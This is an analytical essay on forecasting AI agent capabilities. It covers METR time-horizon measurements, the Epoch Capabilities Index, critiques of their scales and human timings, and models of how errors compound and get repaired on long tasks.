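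Adding long tasks is slow and expensive, because somebody has to spend days on each one to time it. METR had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but had measured human times for only five of them and estimates for the rest. Barry, who has analysed the data for METR, recalled hearing that for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

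METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any statistical decision. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

A month later, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. The results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, and some additional evidence from Anthropic supported this. By then, METR had to weigh several kinds of evidence to judge whether a model was on trend, whereas a year earlier it could have read this off the chart.

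On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work, where models did worse than at coding.

At the start of 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. According to Newsroom America, the November update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But exponential growth can continue at a slower rate, so this finding doesn't show whether the predicted slowdown had begun.

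### How forecasts from the curve did

Late in 2025, before METR had published a measurement for Opus 4.5, one of its researchers informally polled colleagues about what the 50% horizon would be at the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would be above 16 hours (12 answers) and a 29% chance that it would be above 32 hours (10 answers), which implies a median of slightly more than 20 hours. They also thought there was about a 40% chance that the question would have no clear answer, because METR might run out of tasks.

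The longest published time horizon at the time was under three hours. METR's best-known figure, a seven-month doubling time, would have raised it to only about ten hours. The staff's median forecast was double that, so they already expected faster growth.

Cotra published her forecast on 14 January 2026, when Opus 4.5 was the leading model. The long-run trend pointed to a time horizon of just under 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 hours because the pace might have increased. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

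To reach her 80th percentile, the time horizon would have had to double three times from five hours in about 13 months, or once every 134 days. Two weeks after her forecast, METR published its estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023, which was 131 days. She had given growth that fast or faster only about a 20% chance.

By 5 March she had called the forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours.

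The original suite can't settle these forecasts precisely, since they turn on values of 24, 32 and 40 hours and it stops being reliable at 16. The November update uses additional tasks, and the January revision showed how much a change of tasks can move a reading. But it is possible to work out what Opus 4.6's result implies for the end of December 2026, almost eleven months after its release:

| Opus 4.6's true horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 3.6 months |
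|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (bottom of the interval) | 15 hours | 30 hours | 42 hours |
| 12 hours (METR's reading) | 35 hours | 68 hours | 96 hours |
| 66 hours (top of the interval) | 192 hours | 376 hours | 528 hours |

Only one of the nine combinations, the lowest plausible reading with the slowest pace, gives a horizon below Cotra's median of 24 hours. Six are above her 80th percentile. With METR's central reading and either of the faster paces, the horizon ends the year at 68 to 96 hours, about three or four times her median. On those assumptions, her revised guess of more than 100 hours looks slightly high, but much closer than her original median.

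The staff's estimate of 68% for 16 hours looks sensible, but their 29% for 32 hours looks too low. They had good reason to doubt whether anyone could measure the answer.

Cotra's error is less dramatic when expressed as a date. With a horizon of 12 hours in February and a doubling about every four months, models would have reached 24 hours around June instead of December. A six-month error is fairly small for someone who needs to know roughly when a capability will arrive, but large for a forecast that covered less than a year.

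The same reading puts the month-long horizon earlier than the paper's central estimate of mid-2029. Going from 12 to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, which would happen by spring 2027 if the horizon grows tenfold a year and by spring 2028 if it doubles every seven months. But if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 66 hours, a 3.6-month doubling time would have taken the best models past 167 hours in the summer of 2026, when METR had no way to detect it. In June, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but that is a much stricter standard than succeeding at half of a set of self-contained tasks.

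Cotra also doubts that 167 hours is a meaningful target. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each action depends on the one before. A month-long project usually splits into parts, and a year-long one nearly always does. If agents can consistently do 80-hour tasks, perhaps some could manage while others carry out the parts, and together they could make progress on projects of any size.

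She thinks this probably won't work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months, but that it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. In that case the important threshold would be nearer to 80 hours, one doubling earlier than Kwa and colleagues' threshold. Her colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, which would mainly count the work that can't be split.

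### Witkin's criticism and METR's replies

Some critics reject the curve altogether. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that it supports no meaningful conclusions, because of problems with both the tasks and the times humans take to complete them.

Witkin's complaint about the tasks begins with differences from real work that METR itself lists. The tasks are scored automatically and involve no other people, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. METR scored its tasks for "messiness" to capture such differences. No model in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the main result. He also found that about a third of the task groups he could check had public solutions, which models might have seen in training.

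Witkin's stronger objection is to how METR measured human completion times. By his count, each of the 97 medium-length tasks had about three successful human attempts, by people recruited mainly through the professional network of METR's employees. METR paid them by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly, though it also paid bonuses for success and for the fastest time. They also lacked background knowledge of the tasks. When METR compared such people with the engineers who maintained its own code, the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. Witkin suggests that a "five-hour" task might take a suitable expert one hour.

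METR accepts much of this. On its page of current measurements, it advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who knows the project. It also says that agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. One of the paper's main authors adds that AI companies can train models on anything a program can score, so benchmarks scored this way will tend to overstate performance in real jobs.

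A change of context or subject can therefore change the horizon greatly. METR's follow-up work found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons themselves were very different lengths. On tasks where a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software. Other errors make the horizons too short. METR ignores failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that including them would lengthen the horizons by 28–47%.

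METR's main defence is that the slope matters more than the level. If every human time were five times too long, the doubling time would stay the same, but the predicted dates for AI to complete a fixed amount of expert work would be 2.3 doublings later. That is 9 to 16 months if each doubling takes four to seven months. An 18-fold error would delay the dates by 17 to 29 months.

Witkin replies that the errors needn't be equal. An expert can hardly beat a novice on a two-second task but might save days on a long one, so the true curve could be shallower. METR responds that its tasks vary in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error of this kind would have little effect on the doubling time.

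Both sides have a point, and which one matters more depends on the period. The time horizon doubled 14.4 times in seven years, from GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, or once every 5.8 months on average. If METR's times are right for the shortest tasks but five times too long for the longest, there were 2.3 fewer doublings and the average doubling time rises to seven months, which changes the long-run trend little.

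The recent acceleration is much more sensitive to such an error. The horizon doubled every 3.2 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at one hour, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. If the fivefold error affected 12-hour tasks but not one-hour tasks, the doubling time would be nine months, and the apparent speed-up would be a slowdown. This is an extreme assumption, and nothing in METR's data shows an error that large arising between those two lengths. But hardly anyone has timed people on the long tasks, and the METR author who defends the slope concedes that a systematic error there could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

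## Changes of pace and the choice of scale

If errors in METR's human times could create a false acceleration, it makes sense to look for a real one in a measure that doesn't use human times. Epoch AI publishes such a measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score estimated from its results on many benchmarks.

### How the ECI works

A single benchmark can distinguish between models only over a limited range of ability. GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both score about zero on FrontierMath, and recent reasoning models would all score nearly 100% on an older common-sense test such as WinoGrande. But the ranges of different benchmarks overlap, so researchers can link an older test to a newer one using models that have taken both.

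Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that a score depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The slope, a, measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D, scores 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

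Only differences matter in this formula, so the zero and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set both using WinoGrande. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI later changed the units, and GPT-5 now scores 150.

The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, but the scores of the best models still rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). They also track METR's time horizon fairly well. The relationship is

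horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. According to this formula, a year's gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, which is a doubling about every four months.

### Epoch AI's test for a speed-up

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight curves to each, from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity on a finite date. The others were a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with one possible bend, and four smooth curves that steepen over time.

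Flexible curves nearly always fit the past better, so Epoch AI judged curves by how well they predicted later data. It used expanding-window cross-validation, fitting a curve to all the models released before a cutoff, predicting the later ones, then adding one more model to the fit and repeating. The first cutoff was January 2024 for the time horizon and June 2024 for the ECI. Epoch AI had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff.

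Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Two separate lines fit those three best, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as steep. Several of the steepening curves fit nearly as well, so the current rate of growth can't be determined precisely from the study.

WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted its data best. This may be because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused on that setting in recent training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a speed-up hard to detect. The three measures that did speed up are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress on work that is harder to check may not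 have sped up as much.

The cause is also uncertain. Companies began using written reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months. Ho and colleagues used a program to estimate the date of the bend in the ECI, and the result was April 2024, several months before reasoning models became common.

### A straight line from mid-2024

We can use their figures to work out what a forecaster would have predicted just before the change became visible. The best model in June 2024 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a score of 1.81. Scores rose by 0.352 units a year before the change and by 0.689 units a year after it.

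| Date | Forecast at the old pace | Forecast at the new pace | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.98 | 2.15 | 2.28 (o1) |
| April 2025 | 2.10 | 2.38 | 2.51 (o3) |
| August 2025 | 2.21 | 2.59 | 2.65 (GPT-5) |

At the old pace, models would have reached a score of 2.31 by late November 2025, but o3 had already beaten that in April. They wouldn't have reached GPT-5's score until November 2026, 15 months after GPT-5 came out. The forecast for August 2025 corresponds to a time horizon of 36 minutes, and GPT-5's score corresponds to three hours.

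METR's own data show a similar delay. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023, they would have reached 83 minutes by November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours, which that trend would have reached more than a year later.

Even the new pace gives scores that are slightly too low throughout, as one would expect if there was a jump as well as a steeper trend. The example is a little unfair to the forecaster, since nobody had the ECI in 2024 and the slopes come from a fit made in 2025. Ho and colleagues also extended a line from September 2024, when the data already included the first few months after the bend, and it only slightly underestimated the following year's scores.

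In simulations, the method for detecting a change of pace usually caught a doubling within two or three months. It also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so a forecaster who switched trend lines at every alarm would often have switched for no reason. On the real data, the pace rose by a factor of 1.95, just short of the preset alarm threshold of a twofold increase.

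Forecasters can also expect too large a speed-up. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but METR measured GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress had sped up, but by much less than those arguments suggested. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically.

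### Extending the line to 2028

Ho and colleagues also make a forecast, which they call naive, that three more years at 0.55 units a year would take the best score to about 4.4 by October 2028. They convert this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The ends of that interval match their formula only if a week means all 168 hours. Seventeen such weeks would be about 17 months of ordinary full-time work.

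The 0.55 is an average over the slow and fast periods. Three years of growth from GPT-5's score gives a horizon of about 150 hours at the pace before the bend and about 6,200 hours, roughly 40 times as long, at the pace after it. The published interval, which covers only uncertainty about the average slope, contains neither figure.

Choosing between the two paces still assumes a straight line. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to METR's revised data and found that they fit about equally well. Three of them reach any threshold eventually:

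| Shape of growth | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line on a log scale | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |

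The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project's forecasts of when AI will automate coding. The central dates are ten months apart for the one-month threshold and 31 months apart for the 125-year threshold. The fourth shape levels off and almost never reaches either threshold.

A METR researcher replied that the older data, back to 2019, would probably favour the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. Moss refitted the curves with those data and still found little difference in fit. All these results are from February 2026, before METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, so the dates are somewhat outdated. The spread between the dates is more informative than any single date.

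### Lewis's argument about scales

Epoch AI and Moss both ask whether progress follows a straight line, but the same progress can look straight on one scale and curved on another. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available scale for AI capability is the right one for this question.

To say that progress is steady or accelerating, one needs an interval scale, on which an increase of one unit always means the same amount of improvement. Celsius is an interval scale for temperature. Exam marks may rank people correctly, but they don't measure how much better one person is than another. For example, someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4.

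The size of the intervals on the ECI scale depends on the choice of an S-shaped curve. Under that curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 73%. Other curves fit the data about as well. Ho and colleagues tried one made of straight segments, and its R² was 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the S-curve. Lewis grants that swapping curves in this way changes only the details. The larger problem is the assumption that every benchmark follows the same basic curve. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

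The choice of scale also matters for the time horizon, even though that measure seems safer because an hour is a fixed unit. Lewis points out that the logarithm of a model's horizon rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks the model completes, with roughly one doubling for each extra six percentage points. The same test results therefore show steady progress when charted as the share of tasks completed and exponential progress when charted in hours.

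Lewis suggests that models are improving steadily, and that measuring them in human hours turns the steady gains into exponential ones, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as tasks get harder. A child who hasn't memorised the times tables takes many times longer than an adult to work out 7 × 8, but few would call the adult many times more capable. If hours were the true measure of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which Lewis finds implausible.

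The pace can also depend on the definition of the time horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. By that definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the usual 50% horizon over the same period.

### Was the 2024 speed-up real?

Lewis offers another explanation for the 2024 bend. Many new benchmarks came out around that time, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In the ECI's fit, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, so the same improvement in a model raises its score on them more. The formula is supposed to correct for this, but how well it does so depends on the assumed shape of the curves.

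METR's tasks also change in kind as they get harder, from single steps (about the easiest quarter) to longer software tasks. Scores began to rise faster at about the point where models moved from the first group to the second. Longer tasks probably separate models more sharply, because small differences in accuracy per step compound. If so, the ECI and the time horizon may not be independent evidence of a speed-up, because both began to measure performance on reasoning-heavy tasks at about the time reasoning models arrived.

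WeirdML shows no bend, which fits both explanations. Lewis would expect none in a single benchmark, and Epoch AI can attribute its absence to the lack of tools and the limit on attempts. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, because the slopes would look the same if the newer benchmarks really were sharper and the formula had corrected for that.

A mid-2024 forecast that extended the trend line in measured scores was wrong by the same amount whether the models or the tests caused the bend. The cause matters more for future forecasts, because if the tests were responsible, another change in the mix of benchmarks could bend the line again even if the models kept improving at the same rate.

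### Equal multiples that aren't equal steps

Lewis's argument is mostly conceptual, but METR's data allow a more direct check on whether each doubling of the time people need for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. METR's method assumes that it does. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 AI models and compared this with the time people needed. They estimated the shape of the relationship from the data, requiring only that difficulty never fall as human time rises.

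The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was barely harder for AI than a two-minute one. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The old and new estimates nearly agree for the strongest models, so the correction changes the history of the trend more than the current levels.

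Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They calculated each model's ability without converting it into hours, and the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's published points (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on the test suite than of the length of task a model can do.

This is a problem for thresholds beyond the suite's 30-hour limit. Even if ability keeps rising in a straight line, a forecaster needs to know how difficult a 167-hour task is for AI, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between task length and difficulty should stay straight. Suppose there were another flat stretch from 16 to 240 hours, the same 15-fold range as from 2 to 30 minutes. A model that reached 16 hours would then reach 167 hours almost immediately, instead of 3.4 doublings later. The usual forecast would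 be too late by about 14 months if each doubling takes four months, or by two years if each takes seven. If the stretch were steep instead, the forecast would be too early.

### How much the measurements can move

Other checks keep METR's scale but vary the details of the analysis. ErnestScribbler published one on 29 November 2026 that allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. Every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals by about as much as individual testers differ from one another.

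A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would move a predicted date five to eight months earlier or later. A 10% error in the doubling time would move the predicted date for reaching a threshold five doublings away by only two to three and a half months.

METR may have assigned better people to the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test. That would make the longest times too short and could change the doubling time. It would also work in the opposite direction from the error Witkin alleges.

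METR found similar shifts in its own analysis in March 2026. Reasonable alternatives to its success curve lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven. When METR edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the fitted curve became steeper and the horizon fell to nine hours, even though the model's results had improved.

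*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the evidence. The audit covers 62 models and runs to 12 August 2026. Only seven models have both a published estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, too few to establish how one depends on the other. Of the 27 closed models, 19 have no compute estimate, and none of the 35 open-weight models has a time horizon.

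The evidence also comes from very few sources, with METR's revised suite supplying 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results (73%). Those 52 results share tasks, scoring and human completion times, so an error in any of these could affect them all. Costa chose the models and doesn't present them as a complete record, so the percentage would differ in another sample.

Costa also compared METR's original and revised suites using the seven models with results on both. One doubling on the original suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the revised one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so combining the pace from one version with the current level from the other gives the wrong date. For a threshold 5.1 doublings away, the pace since 2023 gives a wait of 28 months on the original tasks and 22 months on the revised ones. Costa concludes that a dated forecast is "a claim about a versioned measurement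 system". He estimates that detecting a 10% change in scale between versions would take about 31 shared models.

### Which dates survive a change of scale

Lewis's argument doesn't affect the date when a trend crosses a fixed threshold. Suppose the forecast is that METR will measure a 50% horizon above 167 hours on a named version of its tasks by the end of 2027. If the chart's units were changed to minutes, doublings or anything else that keeps the models in the same order, the threshold would move with the curve, and the curve would still cross it on the same day.

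The scale still matters for the forecast because it determines what "continuing the trend" means. The horizon rose from one hour in February 2025 to 5.3 hours in November. If it keeps gaining 4.3 hours every nine months, it will reach 167 hours in 28 years, but if it keeps multiplying by 5.3 every nine months, it will get there in about 19 months. The second forecast is preferable because an exponential has fitted the horizons well since 2019. It assumes that this pattern will continue, but not that each doubling is an equal step in "true" capability. The bend of 2024 and the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes are both reasons to doubt that the pattern will hold exactly, and so to allow a wide range of dates.

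It is harder to predict when AI will cross a threshold defined by usefulness. A forecast that companies will hand month-long projects to agents by 2028 requires both a trend and a mapping from the measured scale to what companies do. Lewis gives two examples of how much these mappings can differ. An autopilot may be useless until it makes almost no errors, so most benchmark progress would have no practical effect. A system that made scientific breakthroughs would be valuable even if it succeeded only occasionally.

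Finding the right mapping requires data on use as well as test scores. Ho and colleagues fitted a similar mapping between ECI scores and time horizons and checked it on held-out models, but both of those measures are test results. Naam's comparison with figures from inside two AI companies is closer to what a forecaster needs.

Outside software, human time may not be the right scale. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by METR that found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant work. For such work, even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would be a poor guide to which tasks AI can do.

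## How errors and repairs decide success on long tasks

How suddenly an agent can become useful for long tasks depends on how small errors compound, whether errors cause further errors, and whether the agent repairs them.

### The speed limit on compounding

The 22-fold cut in the error rate that takes an agent from 10% to 90% success follows from the compounding formula. The chance of finishing, (1 − e)^n, is close to exp(−en) when e is small. The product en, the average number of fatal mistakes per attempt, has to be 2.30 for a 10% chance of success and 0.105 for a 90% chance. The ratio of the two is

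ln(0.1) / ln(0.9) ≈ 22

The task length n cancels out, so the transition takes 4.4 halvings whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. At one halving every four months, that is about 18 months.

Halving the error rate turns a success rate of S into √S. The largest possible gain is 25 percentage points, from 25% to 50%. If the error rate halves every four months, the success rate rises by at most about six percentage points a month. Going from 10% to 90% in six weeks would require the error rate to halve every nine or ten days.

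METR's fitted curves are gentler still. Their 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which implies that the 10% horizon is between 81 and about 290 times as long as the 90% horizon. If horizons double every four months, success on a given task would take 6.3 to 8.2 doublings, or 25 to 33 months, to rise from 10% to 90%.

### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a version of compounding that needs no count of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a human would need for the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

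success = 2^(−t/T)

Here t is the human time for the task and T is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

The model fixes the horizon at every other success rate, and so how long each one lags behind the 50% horizon:

| Success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Lag if horizons double every 7 months | Lag if every 4 months |
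|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 43 months | 24 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 66 months | 38 months |

A constant chance of failure per minute also explains why METR found nearly the same doubling time at 50% and 80% success, since halving that chance doubles the time horizon at every success rate. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

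The fit is weak evidence for that mechanism, because other mechanisms fit too. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like an opponent's rating in chess, and explains the data about as well without assuming a chain of subtasks.

METR's data also depart from the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes, but METR measured 15. Ord considered that within the margin of error. The human results are much further off. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which appears to be a slip.)

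### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the risk of failure change during a task:

success = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The constant s sets the overall scale. If k is 1, the risk per minute stays the same, as in Ord's model. If k is below 1, an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second, and if k is above 1, it is more likely to fail. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, with leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at about 0.37.

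This persuaded Ord to drop the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He noted that k had hardly changed as models improved, and that horizons had grown because the risk of failure had fallen at every point in a task. If a low k reflects an ability to recover from trouble, as Hamilton suggests, models had not become more like humans in that respect.

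The value of k affects how suddenly performance changes, because success rises from 10% to 90% over 4.4/k doublings of the horizon. With k at 0.6, that is 7.4 doublings, or 30 months if the horizon doubles every four months. With k at 2, the same rise would take nine months.

Very high success rates are harder to predict. METR's curve and Hamilton's Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord reports that Hamilton's puts the 99% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 99% of the time, at a twentieth of METR's figure. If the horizon doubles every four months, agents would become 99% reliable on a given task about 17 months later under Hamilton's curve than under METR's.

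*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that neither fit can reveal how risk changes within a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. It then succeeds on 45% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant risk, its success rate would drop to 20% on two-hour tasks. It drops only to 36%, because the agent was already failing nearly all the tasks with the short half-life at one hour. The risk therefore seems to fall with task length, even though it is constant within every task. Zhao simulated a mixture of constant-risk tasks and got a fitted k of 0.53, close to the value Ord had found convincing.

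Repeated attempts at the same task help separate the two effects. If an agent either always solves a task or always fails it, differences between tasks explain most of the gentle slope. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, which found that repeated attempts all had the same result in 83% of cases, while about 60% would be expected if attempts were independent. Using this agreement, Zhao estimates that the strongest models have a median k of about 1.9 on METR's revised tasks and 2.6 on the original ones.

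Those values imply a much faster transition on any single task, taking roughly seven to nine months if the horizon doubles every four months and each doubling helps as much as halving the task's length. The estimate is fragile, because when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten strongest models had a k clearly above 1.

A k above 1 could mean that errors pile up during a task, or that longer tasks are harder from the start. Zhao tested the second possibility by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple calculations in which each result feeds into the next. Each chain came in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

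Most of that drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, did 32 points worse on the same first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to about its level on a short task.

These are small models on an artificial task, but the results show that compounding the success rate on short chains can greatly overestimate success on longer ones. Qwen3-8B completed 87% of the 24-step chains. Squaring that predicts 76% for 48 steps, but Zhao's figures imply that the model completed at most 22%.

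### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues found another reason why the error rate rises during a task. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with an assigned number. In every turn, the model received one or more words and had to add their values to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure was in execution.

When models had to answer directly, one word at a time, nearly all of them got the first step right. But by turn 15, even the best model in that test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors, which means an average error rate above 4% per turn.

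To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models lost less accuracy because of a conversation's length, but not because of the errors in it. Telling models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem, but removing old answers from the conversation helped.

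Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing such a feedback loop could plausibly produce a sharp improvement. But OpenAI had announced reasoning models by late 2024, about a year before the change that users of coding agents reported, so removing the loop can't alone explain the timing.

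Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps a model could carry out in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last two columns below apply the compounding formula to their results:

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied error rate per step | Implied success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% | 90% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.05% | 60% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% | 56% |
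| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% | 16% |

These models were all available in September 2025, when the paper came out, so someone who switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5 could have seen almost the whole transition in a day. Even if the best available model improves smoothly, as it may, each user experiences that progress in jumps, when they change models. This jump may be a different size on real work. Sinha and colleagues warn that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks, and they count any mistake as a failure, even one an agent could easily undo.

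### What repair adds

If an agent makes a mistake on a step with probability e and repairs a share r of its mistakes in time, its effective error rate is e(1 − r). Here is the effect on a 100-step task when the agent makes a mistake on 3% of steps:

| Recovery rate | Effective error rate | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 5% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 22% |
| 80% | 0.6% | 55% |
| 90% | 0.3% | 74% |
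| 95% | 0.15% | 86% |
| 99% | 0.03% | 97% |

Halving the share of mistakes an agent leaves unrepaired doubles the length of task it can do, whether the share it repairs rises from 0% to 50% or from 90% to 95%. If the error rate e and the unrepaired share both halve every four months, the transition still takes nine months, down from 18.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured error recovery in 1,259 recordings of agents using websites and desktop programs. Two AI models independently marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. The agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help. Repairs typically took two or three steps, but one took 78.

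On desktop tasks where all three tested models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4%. The unrepaired share therefore fell only from 56.2% to 35.6%, about two-thirds of a halving on a log scale. If error rates halve every four months, that equals less than three months of progress.

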